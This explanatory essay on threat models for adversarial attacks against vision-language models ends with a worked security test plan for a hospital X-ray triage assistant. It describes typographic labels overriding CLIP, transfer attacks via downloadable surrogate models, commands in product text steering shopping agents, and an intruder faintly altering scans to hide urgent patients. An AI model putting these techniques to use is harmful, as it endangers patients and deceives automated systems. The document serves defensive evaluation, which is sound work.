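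A targeted attack is realistic when only one wrong answer is useful to the attacker. For example, a seller may want a shopping agent to buy a particular product. But someone trying to get a banned picture past moderation will accept any harmless label, so a targeted success rate is too strict a measure for that attack.

Targeted and untargeted attacks are equivalent when a system has only two possible answers. If it can only label a payment "genuine" or "forged", any error on a forged payment labels it genuine, which is what the forger wants.

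The assumption that the attacker can't change the text holds when an honest user asks about someone else's altered picture, but not when the attacker submits both the picture and the question, or is a seller who writes the product description. In the web-agent tests of Wu and colleagues, commands in the product's text worked more often than an altered picture did. A test that forbids changes to the text may therefore understate what an attacker who controls the text could do.

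### Whether the change has to be invisible

The small budget is the most disputed of the four assumptions. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need a change that nobody could distinguish from the original. They couldn't find a compelling example. They did find plausible attackers with more freedom:

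| What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A changed picture that nobody can tell from the original | None found |
| Any change that keeps the content | A pirated boxing match, cropped or filmed from a screen |
| Anything that looks real | A disguise that fools a face recognition camera without alerting the guards |
| Anything with the required content | An advertisement in a spam picture |
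| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking over a stop sign is a much easier way to make a self-driving car miss it than preparing a subtle sticker. Knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light.

In a "test set attack", the attacker submits ordinary, unmodified pictures until the model makes a mistake. If a model errs on 5% of pictures and the mistakes are independent, 20 pictures give a 64% chance of at least one error. A defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures makes this attack easier.

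Robustness to small changes may not help against larger ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they changed only the background and left the digit readable, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. They could also fool it by drawing a line across the picture at a random angle, which took a median of six queries.

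### A handwritten label

CLIP has a weakness that takes even less skill to exploit. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) showed that writing in a picture can override what the picture shows. In an example described in The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, CLIP classified an apple as an iPod because of a handwritten note with that word. In another example, from the 2021 paper, the word "iPod" appears eight times over a photograph of a meerkat, and CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%.

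The attack probably works because pictures on the web often contain words that also appear in their captions, so CLIP learned to match the two partly by reading. An attacker can therefore choose which wrong answer the model gives without a surrogate model, gradients or queries. The label also stays legible after JPEG compression and from many camera angles, while faint noise is hard to make that robust.

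These are selected examples, though, so they don't show how often a label works. CLIP also had to choose from a fixed list of answers. A model that writes captions could correctly describe the picture as an apple with a note on it. The attack is still easy enough that every test of a CLIP-based system should include it, especially if the system uses one of the robust encoders that did worse on misleading labels in the audit by Jia and colleagues.

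### The case for testing small budgets

Carlini and colleagues argue that a small ε limit is useful for measurement even if no attacker would respect it. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended such limits as an easily evaluated toy problem and hoped that solutions would carry over to other problems, but by 2018 most had not.

There is some evidence for a broader link. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Gilmer and others argue that errors under small adversarial changes and errors under random noise have the same cause, so reducing one should help reduce the other. But the audit by Jia and colleagues is evidence against such a link for natural variations, so a good score at ε = 8 is not a reliable measure of robustness in general.

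Goodfellow, who also co-wrote the 2018 paper, disagreed with part of it. He argued that the number of pictures a model gets wrong is only part of the problem, because an attacker also benefits if the mistakes are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. Optimised alterations can cause mistakes with all three properties, whereas the test set attack finds whatever mistakes turn up. He would choose a defence by how common attacks are, as in the earlier calculation for FARE. In the paper's example, one defended classifier is worth using only if at least 7.1% of inputs are attacks of the kind tested.

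Subtle attacks have also become easier since 2018, when Gilmer and colleagues objected that they take expertise and may not transfer to the real system. Anyone can now download surrogate models and attack code, and images prepared with them fool several commercial VLMs more than half the time at ε = 16. Knocking over a stop sign is still easier than altering it subtly, but an attacker who uploads an image now needs little extra effort to perturb it.

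Defenders of small budgets also point out that an invisible change helps when a person checks the picture. Whether it does depends on what that person sees:

- **Only the picture.** A marketplace employee approves a product photograph but never sees how a shopping agent will describe it. A faint alteration gets past the employee, while a strange patch might not.
- **Only the answer.** A blind user hears a description and can't compare it with the picture. The attacker doesn't need to hide the change.
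- **Both.** A bank clerk compares the amount a machine has read with the photograph of the cheque. A faint alteration leaves the true amount visible, so the clerk can catch the mistake.

The marketplace seems to be the kind of example Gilmer and colleagues were looking for, but even there the ε limit is stricter than necessary. The seller chooses the photograph and the employee has no original to compare it with, so the picture only has to look like a normal product photograph.

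Researchers rarely test whether an attack fools people. Apruzzese, Conti and Wang note that studies of adversarial phishing pages mostly measured whether the pages fooled detectors, so they ran two studies with 470 participants to test whether the pages fooled people too. Tests of altered pictures also need participants who see what the real user would see.

### What European law asks for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers the security of high-risk AI systems. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* explains that it names evasion and poisoning (tampering with training data). It requires measures against them "where appropriate", a qualifier the paper describes as crucial because different systems give outsiders different access. Article 15 sets no perturbation budget or maximum success rate, so a provider has to justify its own threat model.

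The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026), a recent amendment moved them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

### A hospital that sorts its X-rays

Take a hospital where an assistant marks each new chest X-ray as "urgent" or "routine", so that radiologists read the urgent ones first. Suppose that the supplier built the assistant on a published image encoder, and that the hospital's software always asks it the same question. At least three kinds of people could alter a scan:

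| Who | What they know | Tries | Wrong answer that pays | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient or outside clinic that submits a scan | Perhaps the product's name | One or a few, without seeing the ranking | "Urgent", to be seen sooner | The radiologist, soon afterwards |
| An intruder on the hospital's network | The product, and perhaps its encoder | None, or a few if they can see the reading list | "Routine" for a seriously ill patient | The radiologist, but only when the scan's turn comes |
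| An employee or a supplier's technician | Possibly the weights | Unlimited on a test copy | Either | Colleagues who check the logs |

Following Gilmer and colleagues, the hospital should ask whether the patient and the intruder each have an easier option. The patient can exaggerate the symptoms, which takes no technical skill. The intruder could swap two patients' scans, but a radiologist might notice the mismatch with earlier scans. A faintly altered scan still shows the right patient and the true disease, so when the radiologist finally reads it, the delay looks like an ordinary mistake by the assistant. The intruder therefore has a reason to prefer a faint alteration.

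The setting of Zhao and colleagues fits this attacker fairly well. The attacker can't change the question, and since there are only two answers, any mistake about an urgent scan gives the answer the attacker wants. But "black-box" understates the attacker's access if the attacker can download the encoder. ε also needs adapting, because X-ray files often have 4,096 levels of grey, so a budget of 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 corresponds to about 128 levels.

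The hospital can then match each test to a claim:

| Test | What a good result would support |
|---|---|
| Unaltered urgent scans from this hospital | The assistant rarely misses an urgent scan when nobody attacks it |
| Added lettering, crops and changes of brightness, with up to ten tries | An outsider without technical skills rarely gets the ranking they want |
| Scans altered on the published encoder and other surrogates, without queries | An intruder who gets no feedback rarely hides an urgent scan |
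| The same scans, improved with up to 100 queries | This remains true if the intruder can see the reading list |
| An adaptive attack with full access, at several budgets | A strong search found no weakness, even with the knowledge of an insider |
| Radiologists reading a list that includes altered scans | People notice the alterations, or read the scans in time anyway |

The tests should include added text because X-rays often carry letters that mark the left or right side, so an extra word may not look suspicious. The attack may not work on this assistant, since the supplier may have trained it on scans with many such markings.

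The attack tests should use only urgent scans that the assistant ranks correctly when they are unaltered. Otherwise, the assistant's ordinary mistakes would count as successful attacks. To show with 95% confidence that an attack succeeds less than about 1% of the time, the hospital needs around 380 scans without a single success. This figure comes from the Wilson formula used earlier for commercial models. With 50 scans and no successes, the true rate could still be as high as 7%.

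If the hospital can run only two of the attack tests, the lettering test and the transfer test without queries are the best choice. They cover the easiest attack and the most plausible use of a faint perturbation. The full-access test becomes more important if many people have access to the model's weights.

The hospital can also limit the damage without making the model more robust. If a radiologist must read every scan within four hours, a false "routine" label can't delay a diagnosis longer than that, whether the cause is an attack or an ordinary mistake.
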